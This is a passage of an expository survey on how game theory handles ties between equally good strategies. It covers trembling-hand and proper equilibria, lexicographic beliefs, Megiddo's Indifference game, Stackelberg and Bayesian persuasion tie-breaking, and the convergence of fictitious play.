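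This rule doesn't help when there are two objects of one kind and two of another. If everyone knows that one kind usually comes first, as heads does before tails, each player can choose evenly between the two objects of that kind and expect $6. If the kinds are unfamiliar, neither stands out, and the players again choose each object a quarter of the time.

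## When does allowing for mistakes settle a tie?

Some ties need neither a label nor a shared convention, because one of the tied strategies does better if the opponent does something unexpected. As van Damme points out, a player's best replies may not all be equally good, since some of them may be dominated. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, uses a game like this one:

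| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose Left, Top and Bottom are both worth 1 to her. If she thinks player 2 will choose Right with probability r, Top is still worth 1, but Bottom is worth only 1 − r. Top therefore weakly dominates Bottom, just as Accept weakly dominated Fight in the earlier market game.

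A strategy is admissible if no other strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates it. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) starts from an equivalent definition that shows why admissibility is a form of caution. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some belief that gives each of the opponent's strategies a positive probability.

Nash equilibrium doesn't require this caution. Left is a best reply for player 2 as long as player 1 chooses Top at least half the time, so there are equilibria in which player 1 chooses Bottom up to half the time. She is certain that player 2 will choose Left, so Bottom gives her the same payoff as Top.

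### Trembling hands

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Reinhard Selten introduced what theorists now call trembling-hand perfection. He had earlier used the word "perfect" for a weaker condition, which he called "premature" in the 1975 paper. According to *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996), his idea was that even players who are close to rational sometimes make mistakes.

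To test an equilibrium, we replace each player's strategy with a nearby one that gives every pure strategy a positive probability, as if her hand occasionally slipped. We then check whether each player's intended strategy is still a best reply when the others might slip. An equilibrium is perfect if it passes this test for some sequence of slips whose probabilities shrink to zero. In the game above, any slip by player 2 gives Right a positive probability and makes Top strictly better, so the only perfect equilibrium is Top and Left. In games with two players, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

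Because one sequence of slips is enough, the test can be too easy to pass. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, reproduces an example by the economist Roger Myerson:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Bottom** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The game has three equilibria: (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). The last is not perfect, because Middle weakly dominates Bottom. At (Middle, Centre), player 1 gets 0 from either Top or Middle, so she faces a tie. Suppose player 2 means to choose Centre but slips to Left with probability a and to Right with probability b. Top is then worth a − 9b and Middle is worth −7b, so Top is better by a − 2b.

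| Slip to Left, a | Slip to Right, b | Top | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | −0.0007 |

If the two slips are equally likely, Middle is better. The game is symmetric, so the same is true of Centre for player 2, and this equilibrium is perfect. But if we deleted Bottom and Right, which neither player has a good reason to use, Top would weakly dominate Middle and the equilibrium would no longer be perfect.

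### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, required worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one strategy is worse than another for a player, given how the others play, including their mistakes, then its probability can be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such play as ε shrinks to zero.

Suppose player 1 nearly always chooses Middle. Slipping from Centre to Left then barely reduces player 2's payoff, while slipping to Right reduces it by about 7. So the probability of Right, b, is at most ε times the probability of Left, a. Top is then better than Middle by at least (1 − 2ε)a, which is positive when ε is below one half. Player 1 can therefore choose Middle only rarely, which contradicts the assumption. The only proper equilibrium is Top and Left.

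Properness assumes that if one mistake lowers a player's payoff slightly more than another, the player is vastly less likely to make it. It seems plausible that people take more care to avoid worse mistakes, but Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012) object in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium* that the usual story about trembling hands doesn't justify such a large difference in likelihood. They try to justify it by deriving the pattern from the players' own strategic choices.

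Properness can also determine how often a player uses each of two tied strategies. Suppose player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up. Player 2 can guess which side is up and win the penny if he is right, or he can simply take it. He takes it, so player 1 loses the penny however she hides it. Every mixture of heads and tails is part of a perfect equilibrium. But if she hid it heads up more than half the time, guessing tails would be a worse mistake for him than guessing heads, so he would make it much less often. She would then do better to hide it tails up. The same argument applies if she favours tails, so in the only proper equilibrium she hides it each way half the time.

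The result can depend on whose mistakes a player considers. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens in which two people want the same decision, the right one, but must vote on which of them will make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for himself, a coin toss determines who decides. If the decision goes wrong, each would slightly prefer that the other had made it. Without mistakes, both ways of voting lead to the right decision, so they have equal payoff. A player who allows only for the other's mistakes votes for himself. Under Selten's definition for games with several moves, players also allow for their own later mistakes. At least one player must be at least as likely to err as the other, and that player does better to vote for the other.

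### Lexicographic beliefs

Players can also allow for surprises without expecting anyone to make a mistake. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991), each player has an ordered list of probability distributions over what the others will do. She compares her strategies using the first distribution, her primary theory. If they tie, she uses the second, her secondary theory, and so on down the list. The probabilities are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only if the first letters match.

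In the two-by-two game, player 1's primary theory could be that player 2 will choose Left and her secondary theory that he will choose Right. Top and Bottom are both worth 1 under the primary theory. Under the secondary theory Top is worth 1 and Bottom 0, so she chooses Top.

A secondary theory can never outweigh a difference under the primary one, however small. Suppose Top paid 0.999 in both columns instead of 1. Player 1 would choose Bottom, because it pays 0.001 more under her primary theory. If she instead gave Right an ordinary probability of 1%, Bottom would be worth 0.99 and she would choose Top.

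Blume and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many options, lexicographic beliefs rank them in the same way as slips whose probability shrinks towards zero. For two players, an equilibrium is perfect if and only if it can be supported by beliefs in which every strategy has positive probability somewhere on the list. For a proper equilibrium, each player must also believe that if her opponent prefers one strategy to another, he is infinitely more likely to play the one he prefers.

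In the equilibrium of Myerson's example with Middle and Centre, player 1's primary theory is that player 2 will choose Centre. If Right comes next on her list, she chooses Middle, and if Left comes next, she chooses Top. Player 2 expects Middle, so he prefers Left to Right. Left must therefore come before Right on player 1's list, so she chooses Top.

With three or more players, properness does not compare one player's mistakes with another's. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* adds a rule that everyone must regard any mistake that does not lower the mistaken player's equilibrium payoff as more likely than any mistake that does, even one by a different player. Switching to another tied best reply leaves a player's payoff unchanged, so the other players must consider that switch more likely than any mistake that lowers the payoff of the player making it.

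### The inclusion–exclusion difficulty

Caution becomes harder to justify if everyone knows that everyone is cautious. Suppose it is common knowledge in the two-by-two game that neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Player 2 then knows that player 1 will not choose Bottom, so he chooses Left. Player 1 can work this out, and Bottom is worse for her only if he chooses Right, so she no longer has a reason to avoid Bottom. But if she might choose Bottom, player 2 might choose Right, which gives her a reason to avoid Bottom again.

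Samuelson proves that the assumption contradicts itself in this game. His proof requires that a player might use any strategy that admissibility doesn't exclude. We could avoid the contradiction by stipulating that player 1 chooses Top, but Samuelson replies that something other than admissibility would then exclude Bottom.

Hillas and Kohlberg trace the problem to two conflicting ideas. Admissibility implies that strategies nobody expects remain relevant "when it comes to breaking ties", whereas repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies means ignoring some of them. They prefer to delete weakly dominated strategies only once, and then only strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative in every case. In Samuelson's game, this removes Bottom and then Right, leaving Top and Left. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had derived the same procedure in 1990 by assuming that players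 are slightly uncertain about the payoffs.

Brandenburger and colleagues use lexicographic beliefs to let player 1 both include and exclude Right. She puts Left in her primary theory and Right in her secondary theory. She then *assumes* that player 2 is rational, meaning that she considers him infinitely more likely to be rational than irrational. This is weaker than ordinary certainty, because she still consults the secondary theory to break a tie, which leads her to choose Top. Player 2 likewise considers Top infinitely more likely than Bottom, so he chooses Left.

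The same method works for further levels of reasoning, in which player 1 also assumes that player 2 assumes that she is rational, and so on. In a model that includes every possible belief of this kind, each additional level corresponds to one more round of deleting weakly dominated strategies. But Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that, under a continuity condition, players in such a model cannot satisfy all the levels at once unless the game is trivial. Each level requires player 1 to put some possibilities further down her list than others, so she eventually runs out of places on her finite list. In models with fewer possible beliefs, players can satisfy every level, but their strategies depend on which beliefs the model includes.

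### Ties that mistakes leave in place

The possibility of a mistake can break a player's tie only if the tied strategies give her different payoffs in some case. Clones never do, and neither do player 1's rows in the earlier game where her choice of row affects only player 2's payoffs. Her two rows have equal expected payoffs under every slip and every secondary theory. Neither row weakly dominates the other, and every equilibrium of that game is proper.

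A safe option can also remain tied. Suppose player 1 can take 1 for certain, or bet on Left or Right and get 2 if she is correct and nothing if she isn't. The safe option pays the same as an even mixture of the two bets. It is a best reply only if she thinks Left and Right are equally likely, in which case all three options tie. The safe option is therefore admissible, but no belief can make it strictly best. In Brandenburger and colleagues' theory, a player who might choose such an option might also choose any strategy in the equivalent mixture.

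Allowing for mistakes doesn't break the tie in matching pennies either. Each side of the coin already has a probability of one half, so there is no unexpected move to prepare for. Blume and colleagues consider a similar game in which player 2 has a third option that he never uses in equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies he can also walk away, which costs him $2 and gives player 1 $1 if she has shown heads and nothing if she has shown tails. If he walks away by mistake 1% of the time, this favours heads, but the advantage disappears if he shows heads 49.25% of the time and tails 49.75%. The equilibrium is still perfect, because the test lets us choose mistakes that keep her indifferent.

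Sometimes a mistake could break the tie in either direction, and nothing in the payoffs shows which mistake is more likely. Hillas and Kohlberg give this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top is always best for player 1. When she plays it, player 2 gets 0 from either column, but she gets 2 if he chooses Left and only 1 if he chooses Right. He should choose Left if she is more likely to slip to Middle than to Bottom, and Right if Bottom is more likely. Whichever column he chooses, the two slips lower her payoff equally, so properness doesn't determine which is more likely. Deleting dominated strategies doesn't settle the tie either, because the result depends on the order. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and if we delete Middle first, Right weakly dominates Left.

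## What if the choice matters only to the other players?

If a player's tied strategies give her the same payoff in every case, allowing for mistakes cannot help her choose between them, even when the choice matters a great deal to another player. Megiddo studied this problem with a game called Indifference. Player 1 moves first and decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0. Player 2 sees that choice and then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0.

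Megiddo calls a choice friendly if, among the chooser's own best options, it is the best one for the other player. Player 2 can be friendly or unfriendly in reply to each of player 1's moves, so he has four strategies:

| | Friendly only if she was | Friendly only if she wasn't | Always friendly | Never friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Unfriendly** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

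Player 2's payoff is the same all along each row, but how he replies can still matter to him, because player 1's expectation of his reply can affect which row she chooses. If she expects the first strategy, which Megiddo calls tit-for-tat, she has a selfish reason to be friendly, since she gets 1 by being friendly and 0 otherwise. Player 2 then gets 1. If she expects him to be friendly whatever she does, she has no such reason, and he may get nothing.

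She doesn't have to be sure that he plays tit-for-tat. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he does, and that otherwise he tosses a coin, she expects 0.55 from being friendly and 0.45 from being unfriendly.

Nash equilibrium rules out only two of the eight cells in this game. Player 2 can never gain by switching, so a pair of strategies is in equilibrium whenever player 1's move is a best reply to player 2's strategy. Player 2 gets 1 in three of the six equilibria and 0 in the other three.

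### Why small payoff differences don't help

Private payoff shocks like Harsanyi's would break every tie in this game. Suppose each of the four endings is worth a tiny random amount more or less to player 2, and player 1 can't see these amounts. If each of his ties is equally likely to break either way, she expects him to be friendly half the time whatever she does. Her move then depends only on her own tiny shocks. If those are also equally likely to favour either move, player 2 expects a payoff of only 1/2, compared with 1 from tit-for-tat.

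He can do even worse if she knows his shocks. When they make him friendly only after an unfriendly move, she makes one and he gets 0. He then loses a whole unit because of a preference worth a millionth of a unit, which is why Megiddo objects to small perturbations.

Megiddo would instead let the choice at a tie depend on how the other player has behaved. This changes backward induction, which solves a game by working back from the last move and normally replaces each final decision with its result. At a tied decision, Megiddo keeps two tentative results, one for when the other player has been friendly and one for when they haven't. In the Indifference game, a friendly first move leads to payoffs of 1 and 1, and an unfriendly one leads to 0 and 0, so player 1 is friendly.

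### Is the friendly policy credible?

Game theorists usually call a threat or promise credible if the player would be willing to carry it out when the time came. Tit-for-tat is credible in this sense because player 2 loses nothing by following it, but the same is true of his other three strategies. Player 1 therefore knows that he could return her friendliness, but she doesn't know whether he will.

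The policy is also fragile. If player 2 gets even slight pleasure from generosity, he will be friendly after an unfriendly move too, and player 1 loses her reason to be friendly. Bhaskar's model of support for the old broke down in the same way. If player 2 instead enjoys returning favours, the policy is secure, but he never faced a true tie, because the table leaves out that motive.

A threat is not credible if carrying it out would lower the threatener's own payoff. Megiddo adds an opening move in which player 2 chooses between two versions of the game. Player 1 gets 2 in one version and 1 in the other, while player 2 gets 1 in both. Player 1 might threaten to be unfriendly if player 2 chooses the version that is worse for her. But if he plays tit-for-tat, being unfriendly would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0, so he has no reason to believe the threat.

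Repeating the game makes the policy more familiar but doesn't always make it more credible. Suppose two players decide simultaneously, in each of three rounds, whether the other gets 1 or 0, and both use tit-for-tat. Retaliating in the last round doesn't change the retaliator's payoff. Retaliating in the second round lowers her payoff by 1, because her opponent will retaliate in the third, so she would do better to forgive him.

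Tranaes (1998), in *Tie-Breaking in Games of Perfect Information*, argues that ties matter strategically when they represent credible threats or promises. Tranaes's *Path Perfectness in Games of Perfect Information* adds a requirement that players use any credible threat or promise they have. By that standard, player 2 should never end up with 0 in the Indifference game, since he could have used tit-for-tat without lowering his payoff. But the requirement helps him only if player 1 expects him to follow it, and his payoffs alone give her no reason to expect that.

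### Declaring a tie-breaking rule in advance

Players can remove the doubt by committing to a tie-breaking rule before the game. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they do. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns removing pebbles from a heap, and each tries to collect as many as possible. The rules list how many pebbles a player may take in one turn. Each player also declares a rule for ties. A friendly player chooses the tied move that leaves the other with more, and an antagonistic player chooses the one that leaves the other with less. The rule applies throughout the game and can't depend on past moves, which excludes tit-for-tat.

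Suppose the players may take 3 or 5 pebbles from a heap of 14, and Alice starts. If she takes 5, Bob takes 5 and she takes 3, which gives her 8 and him 5, with one pebble left over. If she takes 3, Bob takes 3, she takes 5 and he takes the last 3, which still gives her 8 but gives him 6. Alice therefore starts with 3 if she is friendly and with 5 if she is antagonistic.

Bhagat and colleagues prove that when the rules allow only two numbers, a player who switches from friendly to antagonistic never changes her own total and never raises the other's. So each player does at least as well when both are friendly as when both are antagonistic. If the larger number is at least twice the smaller, the tie-breaking rules make no difference.

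With more numbers, a player can gain by being hostile. Suppose the players may take 4, 5 or 9 pebbles from a heap of 61, and Alice is friendly and moves first. The totals below list Alice's pebbles first.

| Alice's first move | If Bob is friendly | If Bob is antagonistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Take 4** | 32, 29 | 32, 29 |
| **Take 5** | 33, 28 | 32, 28 |
| **Take 9** | 33, 28 | 32, 28 |

If Bob is friendly, Alice takes 5 or 9 and he gets 28 pebbles. If he is antagonistic, those moves are worth one pebble less to her, so they tie with taking 4. Because Alice is friendly, she breaks the tie in Bob's favour by taking 4, which gives him 29, one more than when he is friendly.

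Antagonism can also lower a player's own payoff. When the players may take 3, 8, 11 or 13 from a heap of 36 and both are friendly, Alice gets 22 by taking either 8 or 11. She takes 8, which gives Bob 14. If Bob is antagonistic, taking 8 would get her only 21, so she takes 11 and he gets 13.

Bhagat and colleagues conjecture that two friendly players never do worse than two antagonistic ones, whatever numbers the rules allow. They tested 200 random sets of each size from three to ten numbers, with heaps of up to 300, and found no counterexample. But a player who could choose her rule separately for each heap would sometimes have reason not to be friendly.

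### Ties that go to the first mover

Economists often assume, without saying so, that an indifferent player does what the first mover wants. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, and in the usual analysis he accepts it.

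Assuming that he accepts zero does not require assuming that he is kind. If the money were perfectly divisible and he refused zero, he would still accept any positive amount, so the proposer could always do better by halving her offer and would have no best offer. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, note that he accepts zero in the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which the players' strategies are best replies from every point in the game onwards. If money comes in whole cents, he can refuse zero in equilibrium, and the proposer then offers him a cent.

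Leader–follower games, also called Stackelberg games, raise the same issue. The leader commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and the follower chooses a best reply after seeing her probabilities but not the result of her randomising. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a weak one, he breaks them against her. Here the leader chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

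| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so he is willing to choose L when p is at least 1/2. The leader gets 2 − p if he chooses L and nothing if he chooses R, so she wants the lowest p at which he is still willing to choose L.

| Probability of U, p | Follower's best reply | Leader's expected payoff |
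|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | R | 0 |
| 0.50 | L or R | 1.50 or 0 |
| 0.51 | L | 1.49 |
| 0.60 | L | 1.40 |
| 1 | L | 1 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, p is exactly 1/2 and the follower chooses L. The leader gets 1.5, whereas she would get 0 in every Nash equilibrium if the two moved at the same time. No weak equilibrium exists, because if the follower breaks the tie against her, she has to keep p above 1/2 and can always gain a little by moving p closer to 1/2.

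The convention is nearly harmless in this game, because a small nudge gives the follower a strict preference and the leader no longer has to rely on the follower's goodwill. The same is true of most games. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which for generic games is a single number.

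### How large should the nudge be?

A leader who knows she can get nearly 1.5 must still choose a value of p. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader. The paper proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

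The example shows why. As long as the follower chooses L, the leader's payoff is linear in p, so it is highest at one end of the range where L is a best reply. One end is p = 1, a pure strategy. The other is p = 1/2, where the follower is indifferent between L and R. In larger games too, a uniquely best mixed commitment generically lies on a boundary where the follower is indifferent. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception because the follower's choice among best replies doesn't affect the leader's payoff.

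The result matters in practice because designers of security patrols use these models. A defender commits to a random schedule, and an attacker chooses a target after watching it. Los Angeles airport has used such a system. If the recommended schedule leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets, the defender is relying on him to choose the one that is better for her.

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) consider a follower who might choose any reply whose payoff is less than δ below his best. The leader plans for whichever of these replies is worst for her. In the example, L gives the follower 2p − 1 more than R, so the leader can rule out R once p, the probability that she plays U, reaches (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, she plays U with probability 0.55 and gets 1.45 on average.

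Gan and colleagues use the inducibility gap to measure how easily a leader can steer a follower. This gap, Δ, is the largest margin by which she can make any reply she chooses better for him than all the others. In the example, Δ is 1 because p = 1 makes L better by 1 and p = 0 makes R better by 1. If δ is smaller than Δ and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a leader who plans for the worst gets at most δ/Δ less than in the strong equilibrium.

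To prove this, Gan and colleagues combine the leader's original commitment with the strategy that most favours the reply she wants, giving the second a weight of δ/Δ. In the example, nine tenths of p = 1/2 and one tenth of p = 1 give p = 0.55, as before. This combination need not be the best robust commitment. Finding even a close approximation to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all games unless P = NP. By contrast, a computer can find a strong equilibrium quickly.

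### When no nudge works

Now change the follower's payoffs so that L and R are always equal for him:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

The follower gets p whichever column he chooses. The leader still gets 2 − p from L and 0 from R, but no value of p makes him prefer L, so the inducibility gap is zero. If he always breaks ties in her favour, he chooses L, so she plays D and gets 2. If he always chooses R, she gets 0 whatever she does. Paying him a penny to choose L would break the tie, but it would also change the game.

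In this game, as in Megiddo's, the follower cares about the leader's move but not his own. If he always breaks ties in her favour, she plays D and he gets 0. If he instead chooses L only when she commits to U for certain, she plays U and both get 1. Under the standard convention, he gives up this advantage, although keeping it wouldn't lower his payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) extends the analysis of leadership to such nongeneric games, where the leader's equilibrium payoff can depend on how the follower breaks ties.

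Goodwill is an even weaker basis for prediction when there are several followers. After seeing the leader's strategy, they play a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that a single indifferent follower might reasonably do the leader a favour. With several followers, however, playing the leader's favourite equilibrium may be a sacrifice, because another equilibrium would be better for all of them. The paper therefore has the leader plan for the equilibrium that is worst for her. It also allows for small errors in her own strategy, because the followers' equilibria can change sharply when she departs slightly from her plan.

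### Persuading an indifferent judge

In Bayesian persuasion, the first mover (the sender) influences the second (the receiver) by choosing how to investigate an unknown fact. The receiver sees the result, updates his beliefs and acts. The sender must choose the method before she knows the fact, and she can't hide the result.

In the standard example, a prosecutor investigates a defendant who is guilty with probability 1/4. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. Her best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and a third of innocent ones. It therefore incriminates half of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. Under sender-preferred tie-breaking, he does what the prosecutor prefers and convicts. Here too, the prosecutor can break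 the tie with a nudge. If her investigation incriminates only 32% of innocent defendants, the judge strictly prefers to convict those it incriminates, and the conviction rate falls from 50% to 49%.

Lipnowski and colleagues add a second possible sentence. The judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally good for a guilty defendant. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. With the original investigation, she expects 0.5 if the judge breaks ties in her favour and −0.5 if he breaks them against her. More evidence of guilt cannot break the tie, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences however likely he thinks guilt is. If she expects him to choose death, she does best to reveal nothing and let him acquit. Her equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

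Ties of this kind are rare in the mathematical sense. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that with finitely many actions and possible facts, almost all receiver payoffs leave the sender with only one equilibrium payoff. This holds whenever each action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. The sender can then shift the receiver's beliefs slightly toward that belief, as the prosecutor did with the 32% investigation.

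One defence of the convention is that a sender strong enough to commit to an investigation can also steer the receiver towards the outcome she prefers. This defence is less convincing if she might secretly tamper with the result. Lipnowski and colleagues study a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. They show that a very small chance of tampering leaves her payoff almost unchanged in every equilibrium if and only if the tie-breaking rule didn't matter when she couldn't tamper.

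### Planning for an unfavourable receiver

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that a persuasion problem is robust to the tie-breaking rule exactly when it is robust to very small errors about the receiver's payoffs. So if the sender's payoff depends on how the receiver breaks ties, it also depends on payoff differences too small for her to measure.

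In the main example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and she influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting referees. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her respectively. He wants to reject an unqualified candidate. If he has any doubt that she is qualified, the long contract is not his best option, and if he is certain, he is indifferent between the two contracts. The candidate can't break this tie with more evidence that she is qualified, because he is already certain of it.

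Suppose she doesn't know whether he slightly prefers the long or the short contract for a qualified candidate. She could let him learn the truth. Or she could choose referees who leave him either sure that she is unqualified or just over 75% confident that she is qualified, which is enough for a short contract. Her expected payoffs are roughly:

| | He slightly prefers the long contract | He slightly prefers the short contract |
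|---|---|---|
| **Reveal the truth** | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Leave some doubt** | 0.067 | 0.067 |

A candidate who maximises her worst-case payoff leaves the recruiter in some doubt. This protects her from a loss of about 0.017 but gives up more than 0.4 if the recruiter turns out to favour the long contract. A candidate who minimises her greatest possible regret would not leave that doubt. So two candidates can both allow for unfavourable tie-breaking and still choose very different policies.

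*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) finds a similar role for certainty when a sender fears the worst mix of receivers. If indifferent receivers do what she wants, she sometimes makes all receivers completely certain of the favourable fact, because then even the most sceptical will do what she wants. In other cases, she uses the same policy however indifferent receivers choose.

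Gradwohl and colleagues confirm that almost all persuasion problems are robust, but they warn that real problems are not drawn at random. An official who fears blame for wrongly approving an application may approve it only when he is certain, and otherwise pass it to a superior. A venture capital fund may choose between buying shares in a company, lending to it, and splitting the money evenly between the two. No evidence makes the split strictly best, but evidence that makes shares and a loan equally attractive makes the split equally attractive too. An entrepreneur who wants the split therefore relies on how the fund breaks a tie.

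## How do learning algorithms settle ties?

How a learning algorithm settles a tie depends on how its code handles equal numbers, which the programmer may never have considered. Code that looks for a maximum normally picks the first tied option in the list. In other algorithms, the choice depends on the starting point or on lucky early results.

### Fictitious play

The oldest learning algorithm in game theory is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. Two players play the same game repeatedly. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy so far and plays a best reply to those frequencies.

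Ties appear almost at once. Suppose both players show heads in the first round of matching pennies. In the second round, player 1, who wants to match, shows heads again, while player 2, who wants to mismatch, switches to tails. By the third round, player 1 has seen heads once and tails once, so both choices are equally good for her. Brown's definition allows her to show either.

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in zero-sum games the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria under any tie-breaking rule. Outside zero-sum games the rule can matter more. In a game described earlier, Top and Bottom always pay player 1 the same, and player 2 prefers Left when the probability of Top is above 2/3. Suppose player 1 plays Top until its share of all past rounds reaches 80%, then Bottom until that share falls to 50%, and keeps alternating this way. Player 1 is always indifferent, so each move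 is a best reply.

The shares change more slowly as the history grows, so each full cycle takes four times as long as the one before. Player 2 keeps switching columns in response, and his share of Left swings between one third and two thirds forever. The frequencies never approach an equilibrium. For example, when Top's share is 80%, equilibrium would require Player 2 to play Left all the time, but his share of Left is only 60%.

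Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play always converges in games where two players have two strategies each, but his proof assumed a particular tie-breaking rule. *A 2 × 2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (1996), by Dov Monderer and Aner Sela, was the first work to show that it can fail to converge without that rule. Monderer and Sela explain in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* (1997) that this failure cannot occur if a player's two strategies never give her the same payoff against the same move by the opponent. She may still be indifferent when she expects a mixture of moves, but those ties cannot prevent convergence.

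Even in zero-sum games, approaching the set of equilibria doesn't mean settling on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, considers a player with two actions that always tie. If she takes the first-listed one, its share goes to 100%. If she picks at random, each share goes to one half. The rule with two thresholds, which is also Moon's, makes the shares oscillate. In some games no rule can make them settle. Here is one, showing what player 2 pays player 1:

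| | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, player 2 always stops, and player 1 can play Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's past share of Top is in that range, player 2 stops, and both rows pay her the same. So if Top has earned more than Bottom against his past moves, it stays ahead, and she keeps playing it until its share leaves the range. Moon proves that in games of this kind, her frequencies cannot converge to a single equilibrium if she starts with no prior beliefs.

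### How ties affect speed

A convergent algorithm may still be too slow to use. Researchers measure its progress in a zero-sum game by the duality gap, which is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's past frequencies. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds of fictitious play it is at most of order 1/√t. A slower rate makes a large practical difference:

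| The gap shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| t^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refutes the version of the conjecture that allows any tie-breaking. In its counterexample, each player picks one of n strategies, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if they match. Player 1 copies the strategy that player 2 has used most, and player 2 picks the one that player 1 has used least. If ties are broken in a suitable way, the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n).

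With three strategies, the construction starts when player 1 has used all of them equally often. She then repeats the third strategy while player 2 alternates between the first two, until he too has used all three equally often and she faces a three-way tie. She now restricts herself to the first two strategies. He does the same, because those are the two she has used least. They play a slow two-strategy game inside the larger one until she has again used all three equally often, and then the process repeats on a larger scale. Each repetition adds to the players' accumulated losses, and every choice is a best reply.

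A player is unlikely to break ties this way by accident. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, showed that if each player uses any fixed order of preference among tied strategies, the gap in the same game shrinks like 1/√t. With ten strategies and only the tie-breaking rule changed, halving the gap therefore takes four times as many rounds instead of a thousand times as many. Their result covers every game in which player 1 wins a positive amount when the players match and nothing otherwise, even if the amount differs between strategies.

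This left open whether Karlin was right about all games with sensible tie-breaking. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presents a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that time spent in one copy cancels progress in the others. In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to every rate of the form t^(−1/k), using (k + 1)² − 5 strategies, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

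Fictitious play can be slow even when the players never face a tie after the first move. But the known examples without ties need many more strategies. The 2026 construction needs 76 strategies to produce a rate of t^(−1/8), whereas carefully chosen ties produce the same rate with eight. Nobody knows whether a fixed tie-breaking rule can be as harmful as the worst possible rule.

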